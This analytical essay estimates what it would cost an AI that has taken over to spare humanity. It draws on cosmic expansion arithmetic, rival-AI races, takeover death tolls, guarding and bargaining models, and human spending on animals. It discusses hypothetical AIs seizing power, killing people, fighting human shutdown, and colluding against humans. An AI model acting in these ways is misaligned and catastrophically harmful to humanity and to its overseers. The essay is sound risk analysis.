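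### Why sparing people takes time

At a hundred times society's present power use, waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.7 degrees. Three more doublings of power use would raise the warming to more than 5 degrees, and another four would raise it to more than 60, even without feedback from clouds or ice. If industry doubled every month, the Earth would go from slightly warmer to uninhabitable in seven months.

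Christiano therefore considers the by-products of rapid industrialization a much more important and more plausible threat than a Dyson swarm. An AI trying to expand quickly might also take the Earth apart for material. To avoid both dangers, it could limit its industry on Earth and build the rest on Mercury or the asteroids, where it would have to start small.

Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He says the delay depends a lot on how fast AI and industry develop, and thinks it would be hours or days on views like those of Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and thinks it is probably the main way that sparing people would reduce an AI's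 resources. Neither shows a calculation for his estimate.

### Turning a delay into a share

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how far anything leaving Earth today could ever travel. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves now will eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light-years, but none beyond. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away to reach, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

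If *a*(*t*) is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today, the greatest distance light can cover, measured on a map of today's universe, is

*R* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*),

taken from the moment of departure to the infinite future. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gets 16.6 billion light-years from this formula and treats the result as a "travel distance budget" that anything time-consuming uses up.

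Because *a* equals 1 today, waiting a year takes one light-year off *R*. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the fraction lost is three times the fraction taken off the radius:

3 / 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10^−10 a year.

The share lost each year is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He estimates that the region contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three of them each year. For any delay much shorter than a billion years, the share lost is the delay in years multiplied by 1.8 × 10^−10.

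| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 parts in 10^13 | One hundredth of one |
| One month | 1.5 parts in 10^11 | A quarter of one |
| One year | 1.8 parts in 10^10 | 3 |
| One century | 1.8 parts in 10^8 | About 300 |

By this measure, a two-day delay loses a trillionth of reachable resources, and a delay of five and a half years loses a billionth. Christiano's one-month delay falls well within his range of a trillionth to a billionth. Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth also holds, since even a one-year delay would lose less than a fifth of a billionth.

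Most of what an AI would give up to prevent human extinction comes from delaying its expansion. Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An AI that left people the whole solar system forever would give up one of them, while waiting a month to expand would lose it at least 15 billion.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that delay should be judged by the relative loss, which is too small to justify haste. But an AI with a fixed amount of concern for people would have to weigh that concern against the absolute loss. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that would give up eight million stars to avoid killing everyone. Since it loses more than 5,000 stars for every second it waits, it would accept a delay of less than half an hour. The share of resources it would give up is about 8 parts in 10^15, far below the trillionth at the bottom of Christiano's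 range.

### How patience changes the cost

These figures assume that the AI doesn't care when it gets its resources. If it instead discounts the future at 1 percent a year, anything it gets a year from now is worth 1 percent less to it than the same thing today. It would then lose about 8 parts in 10,000 of everything it values from a month's delay, roughly 55 million times what a patient AI would lose. It would lose 1 percent from a year's delay and 63 percent from a century's.

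Christiano lists a high discount rate among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people. Greenblatt likewise makes an exception for AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value if they were delayed by a month. An AI with a discount rate of only 0.0012 percent a year would lose a millionth from a month's delay, and it would still value something 58,000 years away half as much as the same thing today.

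Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less reason to seize power, especially if much of the value would be lost by the time it succeeds, and it is more likely to accept a deal from people.

The point about fading value applies only to very impatient AIs. If value fades by 1 percent a year, an AI whose takeover lasted five years would lose about 5 percent of the value, which would hardly deter it. Yet by delaying a month to spare people, the same AI would lose about 800 times Greenblatt's millionth. His point about deals is more convincing. An AI that cares mainly about the next century or two has little use for distant galaxies, and people could give it a good part of what it wants.

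Impatience also reduces the total that the AI stands to lose. At 1 percent a year, a star that takes 2,000 years to reach is worth about two billionths of a star the AI has now. There are about four stars in every thousand cubic light-years around the Sun. At that density, if the AI traveled at nearly the speed of light, all the stars it could ever reach would together be worth about as much to it as 100,000 stars today. The commenter's AI would give up far more than that to avoid killing everyone, so at this discount rate it would wait as long as necessary, while a patient version of it would not wait half an hour. Impatience makes the AI less willing to wait to keep people alive only if its concern for them shrinks along with everything else it values.

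A very patient AI might have its own reasons to wait. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement would be enough, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. A tiny reduction in the risk of failure would also justify the delay. An AI that spent ten years perfecting its probes could move its industry off the Earth in the meantime, and sparing people might then add no delay.

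### How fast an expansion could go

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives one of the few worked schedules for such an expansion. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it is made into more collectors. These beam power back to speed up the mining. Besides the one-third efficiency and the use of half of Mercury already mentioned, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that turning the material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

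On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little as long as each round of collectors supplies the energy to build a larger one. But the schedule is quite sensitive to the five-year processing time, and cutting that to six months would shorten the schedule to several years.

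Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions how readily people assume such projects would soon follow the automation of AI research. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilization of superhuman AIs to develop technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. The essay accepts that AIs might improve very quickly once they do all the research, but objects that hardly anyone has estimated how hard the technologies themselves would be to develop. It proposes taking one technology at a time, stating what the AIs can do, and working out how long they would need to develop it.

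The essay cites Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as a good example of careful theoretical engineering, though the paper makes no explicit assumptions about AI workers. The only public work the essay identifies that does make such assumptions is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labor could double within weeks. This gives some support for fast growth, but a solar power design omits most of what is needed to build an interstellar probe.

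The faster an AI's industry grows, the less a precaution delays its expansion. Suppose that, to protect the Earth, an AI has to start in space with a thousandth of the industry it could otherwise have used. It needs ten doublings to make up the difference, so the delay is ten times its industry's doubling time.

| Time to double | Delay | Share lost by a patient AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 month | 1.5 parts in 10^11 |
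| 1 month | 10 months | 1.5 parts in 10^10 |
| 8 months | Nearly 7 years | 1.2 parts in 10^9 |
| 23 years | About 230 years | 4 parts in 10^8 |

The eight-month row matches the average pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, which grows from one square kilometre to a full sphere in about 55 doublings over 36 years, including the time to process the last of the material. The bottom row shows ordinary economic growth of 3 percent a year. Greenblatt's figure of one month would require either extremely fast growth or a setback much smaller than a factor of a thousand. His figure of a billionth is easier to defend, but it also doesn't hold at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace if the setback is thousandfold.

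The setback could be much smaller. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines begin with so little equipment that an AI could send it from Earth long before its industry there became dangerous. The AI would not need to finish the swarm either. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. With only 1 percent of the swarm, the launches would take 25 days and the Earth would lose about 1 percent of its sunlight. If the swarm doubled every eight months, it would reach that size more than four years before it was complete, and the AI could start launching then.

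The six-hour figure depends on probes that weigh only 30 grams when they arrive and then build everything else on the spot. If they had to weigh 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as an upper limit, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years even with the full swarm. An AI that needed such heavy probes would have a strong reason to complete the swarm first, and would need to leave the gap described earlier for the Earth's sunlight.

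### Burning the biosphere for a faster start

Soares argues that an indifferent AI could gain time by burning living things as fuel. The extra energy would speed up its thinking, its designs or its probes, letting it reach a few more galaxies before they moved out of range. He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

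If the whole planet had this much to burn, the energy would equal ten days of the Earth's sunlight. The true amount is smaller, because the oceans cover most of the surface and hold much less fuel. If an AI was already collecting all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, this fuel could save it at most ten days, worth about 5 trillionths of its reachable resources.

Christiano calls the gain a "rounding error" compared with the delay needed to keep the Earth livable. That may be too dismissive if the delay is only a month, since the gain of ten days would be a third of it. The fuel would also be more useful to an AI that had only just taken over, because it holds as much energy as ten days of the Earth's sunlight, or about 260 years of society's present energy use. But the AI would first have to build machines to harvest and burn the fuel, which would use up some of the time saved.

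### If less of the universe is within reach

Slower probes would reach far fewer galaxies, but delay would not put a larger share of them out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, while probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only 116 million. Ord shows that a lower constant speed reduces the reachable distance and the distance lost each year in the same proportion. A year's delay therefore still loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

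Probes might not be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies, including our own, that gravity holds together. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between the galaxies the weakest parts of their design, and write that ten times as much large-particle dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group. The expansion of the universe will never separate these galaxies, so an AI confined to them would lose none by waiting.

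An AI that delayed its expansion would still lose starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, so an AI that depended on the Sun alone would lose about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light by waiting a year. By coincidence, this is about the same as the yearly loss from cosmic expansion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they lose a far smaller fraction each year. The loss might not matter much to an advanced AI, which could get energy from black holes instead. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent.

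We would lose more by delaying if we had rivals. Suppose other civilizations surrounded ours and were expanding towards us at nearly the speed of light, and that the frontiers would meet a billion light-years from here if we both set out now. Each year we waited would bring the frontier half a light-year closer and lose us 1.5 billionths of the volume, about eight times the loss from cosmic expansion. The loss from a month's delay would still be only about an eighth of a billionth.

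All of Ord's figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The evidence is consistent with that model, but he doesn't regard it as settled. If the acceleration stopped for good, an AI could reach any galaxy given enough time, and by waiting it would lose only the starlight that escaped in the meantime.

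## Adding the cost of conflict

The estimates so far assume an AI civilization that already holds all the power and can delay its expansion by a month without anyone taking advantage. An AI that still has rivals, or that people could still defeat, has more to lose by sparing people. If doing so lowers its chance of winning by one in a million, it loses, on average, a millionth of everything it hopes to control. That is a thousand times the billionth that would keep the Earth intact.

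### Rival AIs

Paul Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains that developing a couple of days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but can win one of them a much larger share of the resources. An AI in a race might therefore wreck the Earth's climate even if it would have spared people in peacetime.

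Suppose that two AIs have equal amounts of industry, which doubles every three days, and that each would have to pause for three days to keep the Earth livable. If only one pauses, the other becomes twice as large as the one that paused. They later divide all reachable resources in proportion to their size.

| Who pauses | First AI's share | Second AI's share | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
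| Both | Half | Half | Yes |
| Only the first | A third | Two thirds | No |
| Only the second | Two thirds | A third | No |
| Neither | Half | Half | No |

If both pause, they lose about 1.5 trillionths of the total between them. An AI that pauses alone loses a sixth of the total, which is more than 100 billion times as much. If each AI would give up a millionth of all resources to keep humanity alive, both would prefer that both pause rather than neither. But whatever the other does, each gains a sixth of the total by carrying on, so neither pauses and humanity goes extinct.

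Slower growth makes a lead less valuable. If industry doubled every eight months, an AI that paused alone for three days would lose about 0.2 percent of the total, which is still far more than a millionth. But if the larger AI could defeat the smaller one, even a slight lead might be enough to secure all the resources.

Rivals that could bargain would avoid this waste. Goldstein explains why in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources two sides are disputing, and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, from fighting. Both therefore do better under any split that gives each more than 40 percent. Two AIs making such a deal could also agree to pause for three days, and each would lose less than a trillionth by doing so.

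The deal would protect people only if at least one of the AIs wanted it to. One commenter on Soares's post points out that AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another expects rival AIs to work together against people, as colonial powers did while they fought each other. A third doubts that AIs would coordinate more easily with one another than with people.

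Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, says slight concern for people would not be enough in an industrial race between AIs, but only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would have to give up a substantial share of its resources to spare people. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this kind of race matters less, though the winner would still have to overcome human resistance.

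Rivalry could even help people for a time. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers people who can move from one AI's territory to another's. Each AI would take less from them than it would without a rival, because if it took too much, they would leave and it would lose whatever they would have produced. This protection lasts only as long as the AIs want what people produce.

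### Deaths during a takeover

An AI that was sure to win would lose almost nothing by taking power without killing anyone, but a weaker one might lose a great deal. Suppose that killing large numbers of people would raise its chance of success from 98 to 99 percent. By sparing them, it would give up 1 percent of everything it hoped to control, so an AI willing to give up only a millionth to keep them alive would kill them. Christiano adds that a weak AI may find it hard to make sure people are no threat without killing them. He considers the whole problem negligible for a very powerful AI.

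Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25 percent of people on average and has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. This implies that about 21 percent die on average when the takeover stops short of extinction. His estimate includes deaths from failed takeover attempts and killings by an AI trying to keep partial control. He also thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since only one of them has to benefit from causing them.

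Greenblatt's estimate is not higher partly because human coups tend to kill few people. Several commenters rejected the comparison. They wrote that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and that those who care only about a country's minerals still fear sanctions, whereas an AI might have neither reason for restraint. Greenblatt accepts that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup leader. But he thinks it could also provoke a stronger response, and that an AI steadily gaining power might do better to keep its human allies.

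He also asks whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's odds of success much more than killing 30 percent. By sparing the additional 60 percent, the AI would give up only the extra chance of success that their deaths would bring. If that extra chance is close to zero, even slight concern for these people could lead the AI to spare them.

In a 2026 LessWrong reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He gives a 63 percent chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and outcomes in which a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions.

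Levin calculates that about 89 percent of people would die on average in a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent. Levin's figure is consistent with his other estimates if the 63 percent consists of futures without a takeover and about half of humanity dies in the 8 percent. About 78 percent of takeovers would then lead to extinction or near-extinction. On this reading, Levin expects few deaths mainly if AI never takes over, and he is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about what happens if it does.

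Levin expects people to fight back once they see that industrial expansion is about to kill them, and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He argues that billions would die while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them, which would probably take extra effort, but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect. He also expects defences such as armies and hospitals to limit deaths until those defences fail, after which deaths would rise steeply.

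He compares this loosely with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35 or 50 percent. But a crash exposes all the passengers to much the same forces at once, while people are spread across a planet and an AI could treat some differently from others. The point about resistance is stronger, though it applies mainly to an AI that people could seriously hurt. Survivors would pose little threat to an AI that could kill humanity many times over.

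Levin's last argument is a reason to doubt cost estimates in general. He observes that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. If a future AI failed in a similar way, it might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests, so people would not be safe just because sparing them took few resources.

### Guarding people afterwards

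Soares argues that killing people would be easier for an AI than guarding against a rival they might build, and this argument still applies after the AI has won. He adds that people would try to get around any monitoring. One commenter suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everyone. But most people depend on global supply chains, so destroying the technology could kill most of them too.

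Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent AI police officers per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. They could also run the habitat and its technical systems. The AI civilization would already have such machines everywhere, so it would only have to make more.

Even if the guards used 8,000 gigawatts, ten times what all human bodies use, they would take only about 2 parts in 10^14 of the Sun's output. But 8,000 gigawatts is about 44 percent of the energy society uses today. Shulman's answer therefore depends on the AI having already grown far beyond the present economy. An AI that had only just taken over might not have enough energy for so many guards.

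Soares and Shulman also compare guarding people with different things. Soares compares it with killing them, and a truly indifferent AI will choose whichever takes fewer resources, however small the difference. Shulman compares it with feeding them, which matters to an AI that already has some reason to keep them alive. Killing people could take fewer resources than guarding them even if guarding adds very little to the total needed for human survival.

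Guards would not remove all the danger from humans, so the AI's expected loss from the remaining danger has to be added to what it spends on guards. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. If that inconvenience meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance would be an expected loss of a billionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times the trillionth spent on guards. If a revolt could only damage a few habitats, the expected loss would be close to zero.

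### Bargaining under threat of conflict

An AI that would gain by killing people might still lose more by fighting them. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues this in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. He expects AIs to compromise with people because, for rational and well-informed parties, war usually brings greater losses and risks than trade, whether or not they share any values. *Freeing Thucydides* likewise argues that even a country almost certain to win a war would prefer some negotiated settlement.

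Fearon's model shows how much people could obtain in such a settlement. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of resources that a war would destroy. The AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and will not accept less, so people can get at most

1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

They can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from fighting, which is the least they would accept.

| AI's chance of winning | Fraction destroyed by war | Least people would accept | Most they could get |
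|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 percent | 8 percent | 28 percent |
| 99 percent | 20 percent | 0.8 percent | About 21 percent |
| Certain | 20 percent | Nothing | 20 percent |
| Certain | One billionth | Nothing | One billionth |

Once the AI is certain to win a war, people can get no more from it than it would lose by fighting. That could still be enough for them to survive. If sparing people would delay the AI's expansion by one month and a war would delay it by two, the AI would do better to spare them.

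Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would be at least as well off as before AI, a higher standard than survival. If technology makes resources a thousand times as productive in human hands, people need a thousandth of the total to meet that standard. An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them will agree to that share only if a war would reduce what it could produce by more than a thousandth.

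Mohseni expects this condition to fail eventually, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output. But the share that people need also shrinks as their technology improves, so the condition could continue to hold if their productivity grew as fast as the AI's. Even then, a good deal would be possible but not guaranteed, because people who would lose everything in a war might accept terms that left them far poorer than before.

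These limits assume that both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, and people think their own chance is 50 percent. The AI will then insist on at least 72 percent and people on at least 40 percent. These demands add up to more than 100 percent, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought before. He applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. An AI far stronger than people would lose so little by fighting them that people would have almost nothing to bargain with.

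A settlement also has to last. If the AI's power keeps growing, it can demand new terms later, and no promise it makes today can prevent that. In the table, people who could get as much as 28 percent at first might later get no more than a billionth. They might decide to fight while they still had a chance, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first.

The risk of being shut down could have the same effect. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns one unit of reward per period and values each period about 1 percent less than the one before. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period, staying under their control is worth about 50 units to it. Permanent freedom from shutdown is worth 99, so the AI will fight if it would lose less than about 49 units by fighting. With no risk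 of shutdown, staying under human control would be worth 100 units, and the AI would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover attempt always succeeds and that the two sides can't compromise, which makes fighting look more attractive than it may be.

According to Salib and Goldstein (2026), current law probably traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, so that both sides would gain from continued trade. They exclude the most capable AIs from their analysis, since those might need nothing from people.

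Thompson is more hopeful, because an AI can't steal what people haven't yet made. If people threatened to produce only enough to live on, an AI that wanted more from them might have to compensate them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can't punish or escape. But a patient AI that could make everything for itself would lose nothing if people stopped working.

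## Comparing the cost with what people spend on animals

People are the one known case of a powerful species deciding what to do with much weaker ones. Paul Christiano uses their behavior to guess how much an AI civilization might give up to keep humanity alive. In a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares, he argued that people collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, though he added that cows obviously get only a small part of that. An AI with the same disposition would be willing to give up more than a millionth of its resources. A millionth of the Sun's output is 2,000 times what it takes to keep the Earth sunlit, which is about half a billionth.

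Christiano calls the disposition "kindness", for lack of a better word. Being kind to cows, in his sense, means wanting the actual cows to get what they want, whereas somebody who only liked the look of cows in a field could replace them with prettier ones. Kindness can be very weak, enough to prompt a trivial effort but no large sacrifice. People kill cows because they get something they value by doing so, and Christiano doesn't believe they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

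The comparison with animals depends on how little an AI that already held all the power would gain by killing people. The best guide to its behavior is therefore how people treat animals that they could spare while giving up very little.

### Money spent on animals and nature

In 2023 a millionth of world output was about $107 million, and charities for farmed animals alone spend more than that. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* covers 211 organizations in 50 countries, which together spent $259.6 million on farmed animals in a year. That is 2.4 millionths of 2023 output, and it leaves out groups that did not answer the survey. Still, Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, notes in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that the movement's worldwide budget is less than Americans spend on Halloween costumes for their pets. He adds that people who made fortunes in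 AI have given tens of millions of dollars more in 2026.

Christiano's claim about cows is correct. Cattle get 2 percent, which is $5.2 million if the percentage refers to all the spending, or $1.7 million if it refers only to the third that groups assigned to particular kinds of animal. That is between 16 and 49 billionths of world output, and cattle also get some benefit from the money that groups spend on farmed land animals in general. Even the smaller share is 35 times what an AI would have to give up to leave the Earth its sunlight.

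The money for cattle doesn't keep them alive. Of the spending that Stray Dog Institute tracked, 32 percent was meant to raise welfare standards, and only 3 percent went to direct help such as rescue, sanctuaries and veterinary care. Most cattle that benefit from better standards still go to slaughter. An AI that copied this pattern would spend a few billionths of its resources on making people's lives more comfortable, then kill them if it had a use for their deaths.

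Other animals attract more charity. According to Inside Philanthropy, a publication about charitable giving, grantmakers gave $2.3 billion between 2014 and 2018 for companion animal work, such as rescue, adoption and training. That is $460 million a year, or 4.3 millionths of 2023 output. What owners spend on their own pets doesn't belong in this comparison because they get company in return, whereas shelter donors mostly help animals they will never meet. Zoos received another $1 billion over the same five years, but they also entertain visitors. Ducks Unlimited, the wildlife group that received the most, protects wetlands partly so that its members can hunt ducks.

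Governments spend far more than charities, though their motives are more mixed. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* counts $220 billion of spending in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", which are projects that protect, restore or sustainably manage ecosystems and also help people. Governments provided $197 billion of this. The largest category appears to be governments' protection of biodiversity and landscapes in their own countries, at about $82 billion. Other categories include wastewater, pollution control and sustainable farming, which mainly serve people. Private companies and donors provided $23.4 billion, but nearly a third of that was for biodiversity offsets, which developers use to compensate for habitat they destroy elsewhere.

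| Spending | Amount per year | Millionths of 2023 world output |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed-animal groups, for cattle specifically | $1.7–5.2 million | 0.02–0.05 |
| Farmed-animal groups, all animals | $260 million | 2.4 |
| Grants for companion animals, 2014–2018 | $460 million | 4.3 |
| Government spending on biodiversity and landscapes | About $82 billion | About 770 |
| All nature-based solutions | $220 billion | About 2,100 |

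The two rows for charity to farmed and companion animals add up to nearly 7 millionths, so Christiano's figure holds even if government spending doesn't count. "Much more than a millionth" is fair if some government spending counts. If only about 0.13 percent of the $82 billion were spent for the animals' sake, that would add another millionth.

The spending in the table also understates what people give up for animals. It leaves out the higher prices some shoppers pay for eggs from uncaged hens, the money some farmers spend to comply with welfare laws, and some people's choice not to eat meat. All of these serve the preferences of weak agents in Christiano's sense.

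### Preventing the extinction of other species

The closest parallel to an AI sparing humanity is people sparing another species from extinction. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012, *Science*) estimated the cost of meeting a modest standard for threatened birds. The Red List sorts species into categories by their risk of extinction, and the standard was to improve the status of every threatened bird species by at least one category within ten years.

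They estimated the cost at $0.875 to $1.23 billion a year for birds and $3.41 to $4.76 billion for all threatened species. World output was then roughly $75 trillion, so helping all the species would have taken 45 to 63 millionths of it. Governments and donors were paying for 12 percent of the work needed for birds, or $105 million to $148 million a year, which was less than two millionths of world output.

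So spending on birds alone was about the share that Christiano attributes to people, and it covered about an eighth of what the birds needed.

The most useful comparison is the cost per species. There are more than a thousand threatened bird species, so each would need around a million dollars a year, or roughly ten billionths of world output, and many don't receive that much funding. This share is comparable to what an AI would have to give up for humanity, though it is about ten times the billionth at the top of Christiano's range.

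The cost is higher if the species also need land. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that protecting and managing all the important land sites for birds and other groups would cost $76.1 billion a year, about a thousandth of world output at the time. Most of the expense is in the habitat, much as it would be if the AI left people a living planet rather than only sheltering them.

Even partial funding has prevented many extinctions. Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Bird and Mammal Extinctions Has Recent Conservation Action Prevented?*, used expert judgments to estimate that conservation prevented 28 to 48 extinctions of birds and mammals between 1993 and 2020. Another 15 species died out, or probably did, in that period. Conservation therefore saved between two thirds and three quarters of the bird and mammal species that would otherwise have died out. People like these groups of animals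 best, so the record for frogs or insects is likely to be worse.

A species can also survive heavy losses. UNEP writes that 73 percent of wildlife populations have vanished since 1970, but that number comes from an index by the conservation group WWF that measures something milder, the average decline in the size of the populations that biologists monitor. Even by this measure, many species have far fewer members than they did, though most still exist. If an AI treated humanity this way, most people could die even though the species survived.

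The more recent estimates of unmet need cover nature as a whole and don't show separately what it would cost to prevent extinctions. UNEP calculates that annual spending on nature-based solutions must rise from $220 billion to $571 billion by 2030 for governments to meet their climate, biodiversity and land targets. The full amount is about half a percent of 2023 world output, and current spending covers less than two fifths of it.

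People leave some of the cost unpaid partly because the benefits go to many people in many countries, each of whom does better if somebody else pays. They also leave much degraded land unrestored, even though research cited by UNEP finds that restoring it yields between $7 and $30 for every dollar invested. What humanity spends is therefore a lower limit on its willingness share, because some people would pay more if they could be sure that others would too. A single AI in control of everything would not have this problem. If preventing human extinction took a billionth of its resources and it did not use them for that, the likely reason would be that it did not care enough or had never considered the matter.

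### What people gain by harming animals

Much less money goes to protecting nature than to activities that damage it. UNEP counts $7.3 trillion that went to directly damaging activities in 2023, which was 33 times what went to nature-based solutions and nearly 7 percent of world output. About $2.4 trillion of it was government subsidies for things like fossil fuels, farming and water use. The rest was private finance for industries such as utilities, energy and basic materials.

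Nobody spends this money to hurt animals. A loan to a power company pays for electricity, and UNEP includes it because of what the company does to rivers and the climate. The 33-to-1 ratio therefore gives a rough idea of how much people want things they can get only by damaging nature, or can get more cheaply that way. It doesn't mean that people care 33 times as much about destroying nature as about saving it.

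Farming shows the same imbalance. Agricultural subsidies total about $410 billion a year, nearly 1,600 times what the farmed-animal groups spend, although much of the money supports crops. Bollard estimates that farms keep about 10 billion animals in cages and crates at any time. They also raise about 70 billion chickens a year from breeds that grow so fast their legs and hearts can't keep up. The groups in Stray Dog Institute's survey spent at most 0.04 cents on each of those chickens.

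When people want to eat an animal or plough the land it lives on, harmful spending predicts what will happen to it better than protective spending does, because harmful spending is several percent of world output and protective spending is a few millionths. This fits Christiano's account, in which people kill cows because they gain a lot by it. An AI that needed a few percent of its resources to spare humanity would be in the same position as a beef farmer, but one that needed only a billionth would not.

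Some cases fit his account less well because people harm animals for very little gain. Hatcheries kill about seven billion chicks a year on the day they hatch. These are mostly males of egg-laying breeds, which lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now determine a chick's sex inside the egg, so hatcheries need not hatch the males. If doing this everywhere cost a dollar per chick, the total would be $7 billion a year, which is 65 millionths of world output and less than a dollar per person alive. *The AI Windfall* lists ending this practice among the things new donations might achieve, along with ending the castration of farm animals, which is usually done without pain relief.

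Competition explains part of this. A hatchery that pays more than its rivals may lose customers to them, even if most of its customers would willingly pay a fraction of a cent more per egg. Competition can likewise keep rival AIs from sparing the Earth, even if each would spare it if the others did and would give up a much larger share of its resources than that requires.

People's failure to help animals comes more from neglect than from a decision that the animals don't matter. Bollard describes an industry that raises between 170 and 700 billion fish a year to feed to mandarin fish, and another that raises between 160 million and 2.1 billion mice and other animals to feed to snakes. Most people have never heard of these animals, and the ranges are so wide because nobody has counted them properly. An AI would hardly overlook the species that built it, so this part of the human record probably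 makes the outlook for people seem worse than it is.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

Someone can give away a great deal and still give nothing to a particular claimant. Yudkowsky made this point with the example of Bernard Arnault, who will not send you $77. An earlier version used Bill Gates and explicitly discussed his charity, which serves his purposes rather than yours. Yudkowsky changed the example because he expected the charity to distract readers, but many were distracted by Arnault's charity too.

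Arnault's roughly $100 million in gifts is about 1.3 million times $77. Defenders of the comparison reply that he gave to causes that earn a rich Frenchman credit with his peers, such as French food kitchens and the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. One commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* accused the critics of singling out one very specific charitable cause and treating it as the obvious one to fund. He thought humans are no more special to a superintelligence than you are to Arnault.

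The usual answer is that Arnault has billions of possible claimants, while an AI would only have to spare one Earth. The same commenter disputes this by imagining humans pleading with GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's AI models. It replies that if it gives humans an Earth, the GPT-99s will want one too, then the GPT-98s, and so on. It is less impressed by humans than by the hominids who first used fire, and it points out that people did little to preserve Neanderthals or chimpanzees.

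The number of claimants thus depends on how the AI categorizes the world, and we can't determine it by counting planets. Even so, the arithmetic favors the critics. An AI that gave away the same fraction of its wealth as Arnault could spare as much sunlight as 1.3 million Earths receive. There would have to be a great many earlier models to use up that allowance.

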